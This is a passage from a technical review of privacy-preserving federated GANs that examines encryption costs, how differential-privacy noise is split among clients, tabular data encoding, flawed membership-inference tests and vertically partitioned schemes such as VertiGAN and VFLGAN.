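The paper's abstract gives 115 seconds as the server's overhead for the entire training, but the totals fit only if the server adds 115 seconds in every round. With both defences, ten rounds of 89 + 115 seconds take 2,040 seconds, close to the reported 2,096. If the server had added 115 seconds in total, training would have taken about 1,005 seconds.

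Encryption makes the networks much larger. The discriminator, which has 109,440 parameters, grows from 0.43 MB to 708 MB. The generator has almost three times as many parameters but is about the same size when encrypted, at 709 MB.

The paper does not estimate how small the ciphertexts could be, but its settings allow a rough calculation. At 4,096 values per ciphertext, the discriminator needs 27 ciphertexts. Each ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 8,192 coefficients of about 100 bits, so it takes up 0.20 MB, or 0.26 MB if the software stores each coefficient in two 64-bit words. The encrypted discriminator should therefore take up 5.5 to 7.1 MB, about a hundredth of the reported size.

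Poor packing probably explains the gap. At about 0.22 MB per ciphertext, 708 MB is about 3,200 ciphertexts, each holding only about 34 of the discriminator's parameters. This could happen if the software packed values along just one dimension of each layer, which might also explain why two networks of such different sizes are equally large once encrypted.

Better packing would probably remove most of the overhead. Both networks would fit in 104 ciphertexts instead of about 6,400, and the server would need about 2 seconds per round instead of 115 if its time fell in proportion. Measurements of other systems support this. PP-FedGAN's clients took 16.3 seconds to encrypt about 420,000 parameters, while Saengtong and colleagues' clients encrypted 6.6 million in 6.6 seconds. The noise would still take about 52 seconds per round.

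Noise also reduced image quality. On handwritten digits, the FID rose from 2.32 to 73.73 as the noise multiplier increased from 0.1 to 2. A multiplier of 0.1 adds far too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. These FIDs are not comparable with those of other private GANs, because Ghavamipour and colleagues calculated them with a small digit classifier instead of the usual image network. They did not measure the effect of encryption on quality separately, but CKKS errors should be negligible at their precision setting.

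Giving both networks the same number of training steps may have made the images worse than necessary. Bie and colleagues found that a noisy discriminator needs many more steps than the generator.

The paper presents membership inference as one of the threats to federated GANs, but the experiments did not include any attacks on PP-FedGAN. The only evidence that PP-FedGAN resists membership inference is the two theorems. An attack on the released generator would be the most useful test, because encryption does not protect the generator and the formal limit at ε = 8.49 is weak.

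### How encryption can reduce the noise

Each client in PP-FedGAN adds as much noise as it would need if the server could read its upload. The server cannot read it, so each client could add less. If no one can decrypt anything but the sum, only the sum needs the full amount of noise.

Suppose $K$ clients each send the sum of their clipped gradients, and the total needs Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2 C^2$. The variances of independent noise add up, so each client can contribute a share of $1/K$:

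$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2 C^2}{K}\right) = \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2)$$

If the sum of ten clients' contributions needs noise with a standard deviation of 1, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. If each client added the full amount instead, the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. Splitting the noise reduces the standard deviation in the sum by a factor of √10 and still provides the required privacy guarantee for the sum.

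Splitting the noise among clients weakens the guarantee for each upload. With four clients and a noise multiplier of 1 for the sum, each upload has a noise multiplier of only 0.5. In Ghavamipour and colleagues' accounting, that difference raises ε from 1.39 to 8.49. Splitting therefore works much better with threshold encryption than with a shared key, because one careless hospital with a shared key could expose every other hospital's weakly protected uploads.

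*A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Truex, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) combines noise split among the participants with a threshold version of Paillier encryption. Its motivating example is also three hospitals that want to train a model together, though its experiments use classifiers rather than GANs.

PP-FedGAN could use this method only if its clients added up their encrypted gradients after every discriminator step, which would require more communication. The clients currently take many noisy steps between uploads, and the noise in one step affects the gradients in the next. Their shares of noise therefore do not add up to one total for each step, so the usual privacy accounting does not apply.

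The paper's settings imply about 940 such steps. Over the whole training, each client would upload between 5 and 7 GB with full packing, but about 666 GB with the ciphertext sizes the paper reports.

The noise must also suit the encryption, since masks and Paillier work with whole numbers and Gaussian noise is continuous. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) uses a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. With fewer than 16 bits per value, this nearly matched the accuracy of adding the noise centrally. The sum of several such noise values does not have exactly the same kind of distribution, which complicates the privacy accounting. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer Skellam noise, the difference between two random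 counts, because the sum of several clients' Skellam noise is also Skellam noise.

### Colluding clients and dropouts

A client knows its own noise and can subtract it from the decrypted sum. Clients who collude can subtract all of theirs. If a client drops out before uploading, its share is missing altogether. Capano and colleagues therefore give each client a larger share. To allow for $t$ colluding clients and $s$ dropouts, each adds noise with variance

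$$\sigma_k^2 \ge \frac{\sigma^2 C^2}{K - t - s}$$

The next table shows the effect with ten clients and a required standard deviation of 1.

| What happens | Variance each client adds | Noise in the sum | Noise the colluders cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay, none collude | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two drop out | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Three collude | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Two drop out and three others collude | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
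| The same, with larger shares | 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Ghavamipour and colleagues report that ε rises from 1.39 to 2.47 when the noise multiplier falls from 1 to about 0.7. The larger noise shares prevent this loss of privacy, but they add more noise than necessary if no clients drop out. With all ten clients, the noise in the sum is 1.41 instead of 1.

Three hospitals gain little from splitting the noise between them. Even without colluding, each hospital can subtract its own noise from the sum, so the other two must supply enough noise between them. Each therefore has to add at least half the full variance. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of 1.22, compared with 1.73 when every hospital adds the full amount. If any two hospitals might collude, each has to add the full amount, and splitting no longer reduces the noise.

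With many clients, the number that might collude makes a large difference. Capano and colleagues trained a federated classifier for handwritten digits with 100 clients per round, and it was 92.3% accurate without noise.

| ε | Noise that no client knows | Up to 50 may collude | Up to 99 may collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 80.0% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 72.7% |

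One way to avoid the penalty is to generate the noise jointly inside a cryptographic protocol, so that nobody knows it. This raised the time per training step from 0.25 to 3.11 seconds in tests. Having the server add the noise to the encrypted sum requires less computation. However, the server must never see the decrypted result, because it could subtract the noise. This method therefore fails if the server colludes with a hospital.

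Client dropouts can use up the privacy budget even if no one misbehaves. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, simulated 100 clients with the connection patterns of real phones. They trained two image classifiers with a planned ε of 6 for each client's data. Because clients that dropped out didn't contribute their share of the noise, the actual values rose to 8.6 and 7.9. Stopping training when the budget ran out kept ε at 6 but left the models 19% to 29% less accurate than models trained without noise.

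*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a conservative remedy in which every client adds enough noise for the smallest group that could complete the round. Jiang and colleagues found it hard to choose that group's size well. Planning for half the clients to drop out worked almost perfectly for one of their classifiers but noticeably reduced the accuracy of the other.

Their solution is to add too much noise and then remove the surplus. Suppose the hospitals need a total variance of 1 and want to allow for one dropout:

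1. Each hospital adds two separate pieces of noise, with variances of 1/3 and 1/6.
2. If one hospital drops out, the other two have contributed 1/2 each, which makes exactly 1.
3. If all three stay, the total is 1.5. Each hospital then reveals the short random seed that produced its smaller piece, and the server subtracts those pieces to bring the total back to 1.

This example covers only dropouts, and the hospitals would need larger shares to allow for collusion as well. Removing the noise takes little bandwidth because a seed of about 20 bytes can reproduce noise for millions of parameters.

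Hospitals are less likely than phones to drop out mid-round. But a buffer like PP-FedGAN's has the same effect as dropouts, because each average leaves out the hospitals that have not yet uploaded. If the hospitals split the noise among themselves, the size of each share would have to be based on the number of uploads in the buffer, not the total number of hospitals.

### Adding noise only at the end

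Encryption could further reduce the noise needed if it also hid the model from the clients. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which clients train an encrypted model without decrypting it. After the last round, the server adds noise to the encrypted model, and the clients decrypt it together. An attacker then sees one noisy model instead of one from every round.

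They compared this with adding noise to every upload. For the comparison, they trained a classifier for handwritten characters with 100 clients over 500 rounds. In their attack, all but one of the clients work together to determine which of two datasets the last client used. They estimated ε from the attack's success.

| Noise level | Noise added | Estimated ε | Error on new data (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
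| Lower | Every round | 9.13 | 1.00 |
| Lower | At the end | 6.02 | 0.86 |
| Higher | Every round | 7.26 | 2.37 |
| Higher | At the end | 4.32 | 1.09 |

Adding noise at the end gave a lower estimated ε and a better model. Clients could also check progress by decrypting noisy copies during training. Even when they did so after every round, the estimated ε at the lower noise level was 8.43, still below 9.13.

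These values are estimates, not guarantees, so a stronger attack could produce higher ones. The algorithms do not clip the updates, so nothing limits how much one client can change the final model. Capano and colleagues consider adding noise to the final parameters suitable only for simple models, because it is infeasible to calculate how much one record can affect a trained neural network.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Yıldırım and colleagues ran their privacy tests without encryption and separately simulated the errors that encryption introduces. They cite an earlier system that took up to a week to train one small image classifier on encrypted data. A GAN would be harder to train this way, since the clients would have to train two networks.

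Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose protocols for GANs that keep the generator public and train the discriminator inside a secure multiparty computation, which lets the parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. This hides the network that trains directly on real records and avoids the overhead of encrypting the generator's training. The researchers aim to make training data harder to reconstruct, but a recipient could still run a membership attack on the public generator unless the training also included noise.

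## Tables whose rows are split between clients

Before hospitals can train a GAN on tables, they must agree on how to represent the data as numbers. Images don't require this step because a pixel is a number between 0 and 255 at every hospital, but the numbers that a network receives for a patient's age or treatment depend on which other values occur in that column. The hospitals therefore have to exchange information about their data before training, and this exchange can reveal something about individual patients. Noise that the hospitals add during training does not undo this leak.

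### Columns with several peaks and rare categories

Suppose most of the hospitals' patients are around 65, with a smaller group around 15. If the hospitals simply scale ages to a fixed range, a GAN may reproduce only one of these peaks. CTGAN, the table GAN on which most federated schemes build, first fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the column as a sum of bell curves. It then replaces each value $c$ with a code for the peak it belongs to and a position within that peak:

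$$a = \frac{c - \eta_k}{4\varphi_k}$$

where $\eta_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of peak $k$. Let the younger peak have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, and the older one a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. Patient B, who is 19, has the position (19 − 15)/20 = 0.2 in the first peak, so the network receives (0.2, 1, 0). Patient A, who is 67, becomes (0.05, 0, 1). The same calculation in reverse turns the generator's output into an age: (0.2, 0, 1) means 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 73.

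If the third hospital treats mostly young people and fits its own mixture, its second peak might be at 25. The code (0.2, 0, 1) would then mean someone in their twenties at that hospital and a 73-year-old at the others, and averaging their networks would make little sense. If the third hospital found three peaks instead of two, its networks would have a different number of inputs and the server could not average them with the others. Categories cause the same problem. If there are three treatments, the code for the second is (0, 1, 0), but a hospital that has never used the third would produce a code with only two entries.

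One hospital can't safely choose the encoding for all the others. In *Fed-TGAN*, Zhao, Kunar and colleagues (2021) fitted the mixture model that encodes an age column to 1% of the data, all of it from people between about 75 and 90. Although the GAN then trained on all the data, the ages it generated looked nothing like the real ones.

Rare categories are also difficult to learn. If 9,900 patients had the standard treatment and 100 had an experimental one, only about 1% of the rows in a random batch would show the experimental one, and the generator could ignore it with little increase in its loss. CTGAN therefore picks a categorical column at random, picks a category with a probability proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, and trains on rows that match. The logarithms of 9,900 and 100 are 9.2 and 4.6, so the experimental treatment comes up a third of the time when CTGAN picks this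 column. The discriminator then sees each of the 100 patients about 33 times as often, which helps the generator learn about them but also gives the discriminator more opportunity to memorise them.

### How HT-Fed-GAN works

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *HT-Fed-GAN*, adapted these methods to hospitals that hold different patients with the same disease. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The hospitals fit one shared mixture to each continuous column, using additive encryption.
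2. The hospitals send the server their categories and how often each occurs. The server returns a common list with the overall frequencies, and each hospital fills in zeros for categories it lacks.
3. Each hospital trains a generator and a discriminator on its encoded rows. It picks categories by the logarithm of their overall frequency.
4. Gaussian noise goes into the parameters of each hospital's discriminator, and the server averages both networks.
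5. After each round, the scheme works out how much of the privacy budget the training has used, and stops when none is left.

The hospitals fit the mixture in several passes. In each pass, every hospital calculates the probability that each patient belongs to each peak, then adds up the probabilities for each peak. Suppose the older peak accounts for 5,000 patients at the first hospital, 2,500 at the second and 500 at the third, and their ages total 330,000, 162,500 and 27,500 years. Together, the hospitals have 8,000 patients in this peak, with ages totalling 520,000 years, so its new mean is 65. The hospitals then use the new mean to update the peak's spread, and repeat these steps until the fit stops improving. On the ages in a census table, the shared mixture fitted almost as well as one fitted to pooled data.

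The encryption can't work exactly as the paper describes. Duan and colleagues say the server only performs additions, but their algorithm also has it divide by the number of patients in each peak and check whether the fit has improved. An additive scheme can't do either on encrypted numbers. The hospitals could do these steps themselves, since they all hold the secret key. The server also has to read the category names to match them, so it would learn that a hospital has used a rare treatment even if the count is encrypted.

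### Data quality on five tables

Duan and colleagues tested the scheme with three clients. They divided each table by the values in one column, so the clients held very different data.

| Table | Rows | Split by | Training rows at the three clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 32,561 | Education | 12,053 / 9,551 / 1,189 |
| Network intrusions | 494,021 | Connection status | 264,731 / 61,235 / 19,849 |
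| Card payments | 284,807 | Amount | 159,207 / 38,001 / 2,157 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | Elevation | 919 / 204,871 / 200,919 |
| Heart failure | 299 | Age | 31 / 126 / 53 |

Duan and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic tables and tested them on real rows. The next table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds; 1 is perfect. For intrusions and forest cover, the score is the average over seven classes. The baseline is DP-FedAvg-GAN, the scheme for phones, which they adapted from images to tables.

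| Table | Real data | HT-Fed-GAN, no noise | HT-Fed-GAN, noise | DP-FedAvg-GAN, no noise | DP-FedAvg-GAN, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Network intrusions | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Card payments | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 | failed | failed |
| Forest cover | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Heart failure | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

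HT-Fed-GAN was better in every comparison, and DP-FedAvg-GAN had mode collapse every time on the card payments. This is good evidence that a table GAN needs the shared encoding and conditional sampling, but DP-FedAvg-GAN was a weak baseline because it had neither. The comparison did not include Fed-TGAN, which has both and had appeared the year before.

Some results are odd. Classifiers detected card fraud better when trained on synthetic payments than on real ones, and better still when noise was added. Fraud is very rare in the real data, so conditional sampling may have produced more examples of it. When the task was to predict a number instead of a class, noise almost halved the error on the network-intrusion data, from 0.75 to 0.39. There is no clear reason why noise would help that much, and the improvement could be luck, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied across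 repeated training runs. On the heart-failure table, which is the smallest, models trained on data from DP-FedAvg-GAN predicted ages better than those trained on data from HT-Fed-GAN.

### What the attack test measures

HT-Fed-GAN is one of very few federated GANs whose designers have run a membership attack on it. Their attacker has only the released table and uses a LOGAN-style attack, with CTGAN as the substitute GAN. These are the attack's F1 scores:

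| Table | HT-Fed-GAN, no noise | HT-Fed-GAN, noise | DP-FedAvg-GAN, no noise | DP-FedAvg-GAN, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.562 | 0.541 |
| Network intrusions | 0.533 | 0.431 | 0.565 | 0.456 |
| Card payments | 0.567 | 0.465 | failed | failed |
| Forest cover | 0.567 | 0.465 | 0.563 | 0.626 |
| Heart failure | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.578 | 0.513 |

Duan and colleagues write that an F1 score below 0.5 means the attack succeeded, but they presumably meant that it failed. Taken literally, their statement would mean that noise made HT-Fed-GAN vulnerable on all five tables, and they conclude the opposite.

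Even with that correction, 0.5 does not separate success from failure. Half of the test records had the label "member". An attacker who ignores the records and answers "member" at random for a share $q$ of them would be right half the time and find a share $q$ of the members, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times q}{0.5 + q} = \frac{q}{q + 0.5}$$

Answering "member" every time gives 0.67, which is higher than any score in the table. Random guessing with $q$ between 0.38 and 0.84 could produce all of the table's scores. The scores may therefore be lower with noise only because the attack answered "member" less often.

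The larger problem is that the other half of the test records are synthetic rows, when they should be real people who were not in the training data. An attack that could tell real rows from synthetic ones would do very well in this test even if it could not detect membership. It would label every leukaemia patient in the country a member, and the test would not reveal the mistake because it includes no real non-members. The test can also make a dangerous generator look safe. If a generator copied the hospitals' table row for row, the "members" and "non-members" in the test would be identical, and no attack could separate them. The scores therefore provide no evidence either way on whether HT-Fed-GAN resists membership inference.

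### The stated privacy guarantee

Without a valid attack test, the case for HT-Fed-GAN's privacy depends on its formal guarantee, which the paper gives as ε = 0.5 and δ = 9.8. But δ works as a probability, and when it is 1 or more, any procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy, even one that publishes every patient's record.

The value also doesn't work in the paper's own formula for the standard deviation of the noise:

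$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the most that the protected data can change the parameters. With δ = 9.8, the logarithm is −2.06, so the formula requires the square root of a negative number. The publisher's page for *HT-Fed-GAN* (2022) has no correction notice. In the master's thesis *Federated Learning for Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2023), Leitner calls the δ "questionably chosen" and notes that the code was not published. The code might have shown how much noise the experiments used.

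An exponent may be missing. If δ were 0.000098, the noise on every parameter would need a standard deviation of 8.7 times the sensitivity, even for a single round. With that much noise and three clients, the discriminator should learn almost nothing useful. Yet the F1 score on the income table fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, which suggests that the actual noise was much smaller.

The paper also leaves unclear whom the noise is meant to protect. It defines differential privacy at the record level but describes the noise as user-level, which in this setting would mean protecting a whole hospital. Its argument that the generator needs no noise of its own relies on post-processing, which applies only if the generator trains against a discriminator that already has noise. But the paper adds the noise just before the server averages the networks. If a hospital's generator has already trained against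 the noise-free discriminator by then, it has learned from unprotected patient data, and the hospital uploads it without any noise.

Fixing all of this would still not cover the first two steps of the scheme, which compute exact mixtures and category counts. Encryption hides each hospital's contribution from the server, but the hospitals decrypt the totals, and the released table depends on them. Someone who knew every other patient's record could calculate the mixture with and without patient B and check which version matches. No finite ε holds for a statistic that can reveal B's presence this way, so HT-Fed-GAN as a whole has no differential privacy guarantee.

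### Evidence that preprocessing leaks

A real attacker won't know every other record, but may not need to. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested an attack that uses only simple statistics of the synthetic table. They worked with a table of 4,898 wines and two centrally trained generators, PrivBayes and MST, which are not GANs. Both add noise to counts of how often values occur together, and need continuous columns divided into bins first. The experiment went as follows:

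1. Pick the wine that differs most from the others. In two columns its values were 289 and 440, while no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5.
2. Run the whole process 200 times with this wine in the data and 200 times without it, including the choice of bins.
3. Calculate the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of every column in each synthetic table.
4. Train a classifier on half of the tables to recognise from these statistics whether the wine was in the data, and test it on the other half.

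When the bins ran from the smallest to the largest value in the data, the attack was almost always right, even though the generator and the method of dividing the range each had ε = 1. With the unusual wine in the data, the top bin ends at 440, and without it at 366.5, so a synthetic value of 400 shows that the wine was in the data. When the range came from outside the data, or from a differentially private estimate, the attack was no better than guessing in all but one case. Raising ε to 100 for both the preprocessing and the generator did not help the attack. The attack also failed on an unusual wine whose values were within the range of the others. Most of the leak therefore came from the exact range rather than the generators.

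Ganev and colleagues did not test Gaussian mixtures, but these could leak in a similar way. CTGAN's generator keeps the position $a$ between −1 and 1, so a synthetic value can't be more than four standard deviations from the mean of its peak. Suppose the highest peak in the hospitals' white-cell counts contains four patients, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 10. No synthetic count can exceed 340. Adding patient B, whose count is 440, raises the peak's mean to 328 and its standard deviation to about 57, which raises the limit to about 555. Anyone who sees a synthetic count of 400 could conclude that the data included a patient like B. An actual fit would smooth these numbers somewhat, but a patient with extreme values would still have a large effect on a small peak.

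Like batch normalisation, preprocessing can weaken DP-SGD by letting one patient's record affect how the network processes others. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that this can happen when duplicates are removed from the data. Whether one record stays can depend on whether another is present, so adding a single person can change many rows. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, report that an attack exploiting this dependence increased the measured ε of DP-SGD more than fivefold. A shared mixture creates the same kind of dependence, since adding B shifts the peak slightly, which changes the encoded value of every patient in that peak.

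Hu and colleagues prove that this extra privacy loss can be small. Their limit depends on how many encoded records one person can change, and by how much. For a large peak, the change would be tiny. But the limit applies only when preprocessing influences nothing except the input to private training. It therefore doesn't fully cover HT-Fed-GAN, which also uses the exact mixture after training to turn the generator's output back into ages and blood counts.

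The hospitals can avoid the problem in two ways. The first is to take the categories from a published list of treatment codes and the ranges from medical reference works, which uses none of the privacy budget. Ganev and colleagues recommend this wherever a trustworthy outside source exists. The second is to add noise to the totals before encrypting them. One patient adds at most 1 to the patient counts across all peaks, and at most 110 to the age total if the hospitals cap ages at 110, so the required noise is easy to calculate. But each pass of the fitting would use some of the privacy budget, leaving less for the GAN.

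### Fed-TGAN and a later variant

Fed-TGAN also averages a CTGAN's generator and discriminator, but its encoding step is simpler and reveals more to the server. Each hospital sends the server its category counts and a mixture fitted to each of its continuous columns. The server draws as many artificial values from each hospital's mixture as that hospital has rows, pools them, and fits the final mixture to the pool. This needs only one exchange and no encryption, but the server can read each hospital's statistics separately. It would learn, for instance, that the third hospital has 1,000 patients and that most of them are young.

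The server uses the same statistics to decide how much each hospital should count in the average. For every column, it measures how far the hospital's distribution is from the overall one, using one distance for categories and another for numbers. It scales these distances so that every column has the same importance, then adds them up for each hospital. Suppose the first two hospitals each account for 20% of the total distance and the third, with its young patients, for 60%. Their similarity scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The server combines these with the hospitals' shares of the patients, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it adds the two, the results are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.5. A softmax, which raises $e$ to each value and divides by the total, then produces the weights:

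$$W_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19. The third hospital's weight is therefore almost twice its share of patients, even though its data are the least typical. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them would give it a weight of 0.26. The softmax flattens the differences so much that small hospitals always get more weight than their share of patients. That could make the table more representative of unusual patients, but it also gives more influence to the discriminator most likely to have overfitted.

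Zhao and colleagues tested the weighting on 40,000 rows from each of four tables. In the most demanding test, four clients had 10,000 ordinary rows each, and a fifth had a single row repeated 40,000 times. The results table gives the average distance between real and synthetic columns, where lower is better.

| Table | Categories: weights from size only | Categories: size and similarity | Numbers: weights from size only | Numbers: size and similarity |
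|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.261 | 0.149 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Forest cover | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| Card payments | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Network intrusions | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

Weighting clients by similarity helped every time, but no real hospital would resemble the fifth client. A hospital that specialises in young patients also differs from the others, yet a joint table needs its data. In another test, one client had 40,000 rows and four had 500 each, all from the same distribution, and Fed-TGAN's weights clearly beat equal weights only on the network intrusion data. Fed-TGAN also produced better data than a centrally trained CTGAN, but in that test each of five clients had a full copy of the table, so Fed-TGAN went through the data five times as often.

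Zhao and colleagues also compared Fed-TGAN with a version of MD-GAN for tables. Communication took 30% as long in Fed-TGAN as in MD-GAN, even though MD-GAN's messages are small when the data are rows of a table. One reason is that MD-GAN sends many messages, and each had to move between the graphics card and main memory, which takes time however small the message is.

Fed-TGAN has no formal privacy guarantee. Zhao and colleagues call it privacy-preserving because the server never sees the rows. They leave differential privacy and encryption to future work, and they ran no membership attack. In their standard setup, the server would receive 500 readable versions of each hospital's discriminator. Averaging after every ten passes through the data instead of every pass would reduce this to 50. In their tests, averaging less often did not make the synthetic data noticeably worse.

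Leitner's own scheme, DP-Fed-CTGAN, adds noise to the discriminator's gradients at each hospital, so it aims to protect individual records even from the server. He considers sharing category counts an unnecessary threat to privacy and keeps them at the hospitals during training. But the hospitals still send lists of their categories and the parameters of their mixtures without noise, and the server can estimate the category frequencies later, when it generates synthetic data. To generate 10,000 rows, it asks the third hospital for 1,000 categories, which the hospital draws at random according to their true frequencies. With ten categorical columns, the server gets about 100 draws from each.

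Conditional sampling also makes the usual privacy accounting for record-level noise inaccurate, because that accounting is based on every patient being equally likely to be in a batch. In the earlier example, the 100 patients with the experimental treatment are sampled far more often than under uniform sampling, so their real privacy loss would be greater than the reported ε.

### How to test these schemes properly

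A valid test needs real people on both sides. For the three hospitals, it could work like this:

1. Before any preprocessing, each hospital sets aside a random tenth of its patients as non-members and another tenth as reference data for the attacker.
2. The hospitals run the complete scheme on the remaining patients, including the shared encoding.
3. The testers run several attacks on the synthetic table. They choose the best attack and its threshold on one group of members and non-members.
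4. They measure the true positive rate at a low false positive rate on a different group.

Every hospital has to contribute to both groups in the same proportion. Otherwise an attack could succeed by recognising the third hospital's young patients. The attacks also have to encode the records without using the training data. Ward and colleagues' software does this by fitting the attacker's encoding only to the synthetic or reference data.

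Such a test measures the risk to ordinary patients. For patients like B, the hospitals would do better to copy Ganev and colleagues' design and run the whole scheme 200 times with B and 200 times without. They would train the attack on half of the resulting tables and test it on the rest, 100 of each kind. If the attack classified all 200 test tables correctly, its true positive rate would very likely be above 97% and its false positive rate below 3%. The real ε would then be at least ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5, enough to refute a stated value of 0.5.

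Training 400 federated GANs takes a lot of computation, but the hospitals can simulate all three clients on one machine with public patient data. They can also check the encoding separately by fitting only the mixtures with and without B, which requires no GAN. To cover the server and the other hospitals as possible attackers, the attacks should also use the mixtures, the category counts and every readable version of the networks that those parties receive in each scheme. If HT-Fed-GAN's noise is meant to protect everything a client holds, the test should leave out a whole hospital instead of one patient.

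## Tables whose columns are split between clients

Suppose the first hospital wants to study how income and occupation affect the outcome of leukaemia treatment. It holds blood counts, treatments and outcomes for 6,000 patients, while a health insurer holds the incomes, occupations and claims of some of the same people. The two could train a GAN, without showing each other their columns, to produce complete synthetic rows. Unlike with row-split tables, the parties must first find out which of their rows describe the same person, and the generator must learn links between columns that neither party can see together.

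### Matching reveals who is in the table

*Distributed GAN-Based Privacy-Preserving Publication of Vertically-Partitioned Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to match records. Both parties need a common identifier, such as a phone number. They run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the identifiers on both lists without revealing the others. Each party then keeps only the records of people on both lists and sorts them by identifier, so that row 17 describes the same person in both tables.

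The protocol protects people who are on only one list, but each party learns exactly who is on both. If 2,000 of the hospital's leukaemia patients are customers of the insurer, the insurer gets a list of 2,000 customers with leukaemia. This happens before training begins, and privacy noise added later can't undo it. The hospital could reduce the harm by matching all its patients and including the diagnosis as a column. The insurer would then learn only that these customers had been to the hospital.

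After matching, the insurer has no reason to mount a membership attack, because it already knows whose records are in the training data. It may still want the hospital's information about each customer, such as patient B's blood counts, and the hospital may want the customers' incomes. The membership threat comes mainly from recipients of the synthetic table, who have never seen the matched list. An independent server falls between the insurer and these recipients, because it handles numbered rows without knowing whose they are.

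### VertiGAN

In VertiGAN, the scheme that Jiang and colleagues propose, the server holds a generator whose first layers serve all the columns. The later layers form separate branches, one for each party's columns. Each party has a discriminator for its own columns. A round works as follows:

1. The server sends the parties the generator and a random seed.
2. The seed makes both parties pick the same patients and the same random vectors for the generator.
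3. Each party trains its discriminator on its own columns with DP-SGD.
4. Each party calculates how the generator should change to fool its discriminator, and sends this gradient to the server.
5. The server adds up the gradients and updates the generator.

The parties never share their real records or discriminators. But the algorithm as printed sends each party the whole generator, so the insurer can produce synthetic blood counts in every round.

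Each party's ε covers only its own columns. Patient B is in both tables, so a recipient looking for B can combine what leaks from each. If each party uses ε = 8, the guarantee for B's complete row could weaken to an ε of roughly 16.

The privacy accounting also assumes that attackers don't know which records are in each batch. Here both parties know, and so does the server, which chose the seed. In Bie and colleagues' setting, ε was 10 after 450,000 steps, about 960 of which would use any given record. For someone who knows which 960, the Rényi formula gives an ε of about 630, which is too large to place a useful limit on what the insurer could infer about B's blood counts.

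At ε = 8, classifiers trained on VertiGAN's data were around 2% to 15% more accurate than those trained on data from earlier statistical methods. The tests used six tables with between 68 and 1,501 attributes. Two of the tables had only about 10,000 records, and Jiang and colleagues drew 100,000 from each with replacement. Each original record therefore appeared about ten times, which raises the ε for that record to as much as 80, so the results on those two tables are weak evidence of quality at ε = 8.

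A more basic weakness of VertiGAN is that no discriminator receives a complete row. Suppose half the patients have intensive treatment and high claims, and the other half have standard treatment and low claims. A generator that paired treatments and claims at random would still pass both discriminators, because each column would have the right proportions. Apart from chance variation between batches, VertiGAN would learn the same thing if the insurer shuffled its rows. The parties therefore gain little from telling each other which customers they share.

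Jiang and colleagues found that VertiGAN preserved correlations better than the statistical methods. But in about half of all column pairs in an evenly split table, both columns belong to the same party, and VertiGAN can learn the correlations within those pairs.

### VFLGAN adds a discriminator for whole rows

Yuan, Yang and colleagues, in *VFLGAN*, published in 2024, address this weakness with a shared discriminator on the server. Each party also has its own generator and discriminator. Training works as follows:

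1. Both generators start from the same random vector, and each produces its own part of a synthetic row.
2. Each party passes its parts of real and synthetic rows through the first layers of its discriminator. It sends the server the output, a list of numbers called an intermediate feature.
3. The server joins the features for each row, and the shared discriminator scores the whole row.
4. The server returns gradients, which the parties use to update their own networks.

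The discriminators minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(D_i, \tilde{x}_i, x_i) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}(D_s, \tilde{f}, f)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a discriminator separates real from synthetic data. $D_i$ is party $i$'s discriminator, $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ are its real and synthetic columns, $D_s$ is the shared discriminator, and $f$ and $\tilde{f}$ are the joined features. VertiGAN has only the first term. With the second, a generator that paired intensive treatment with low claims would lose, because the shared discriminator never sees that combination in real rows.

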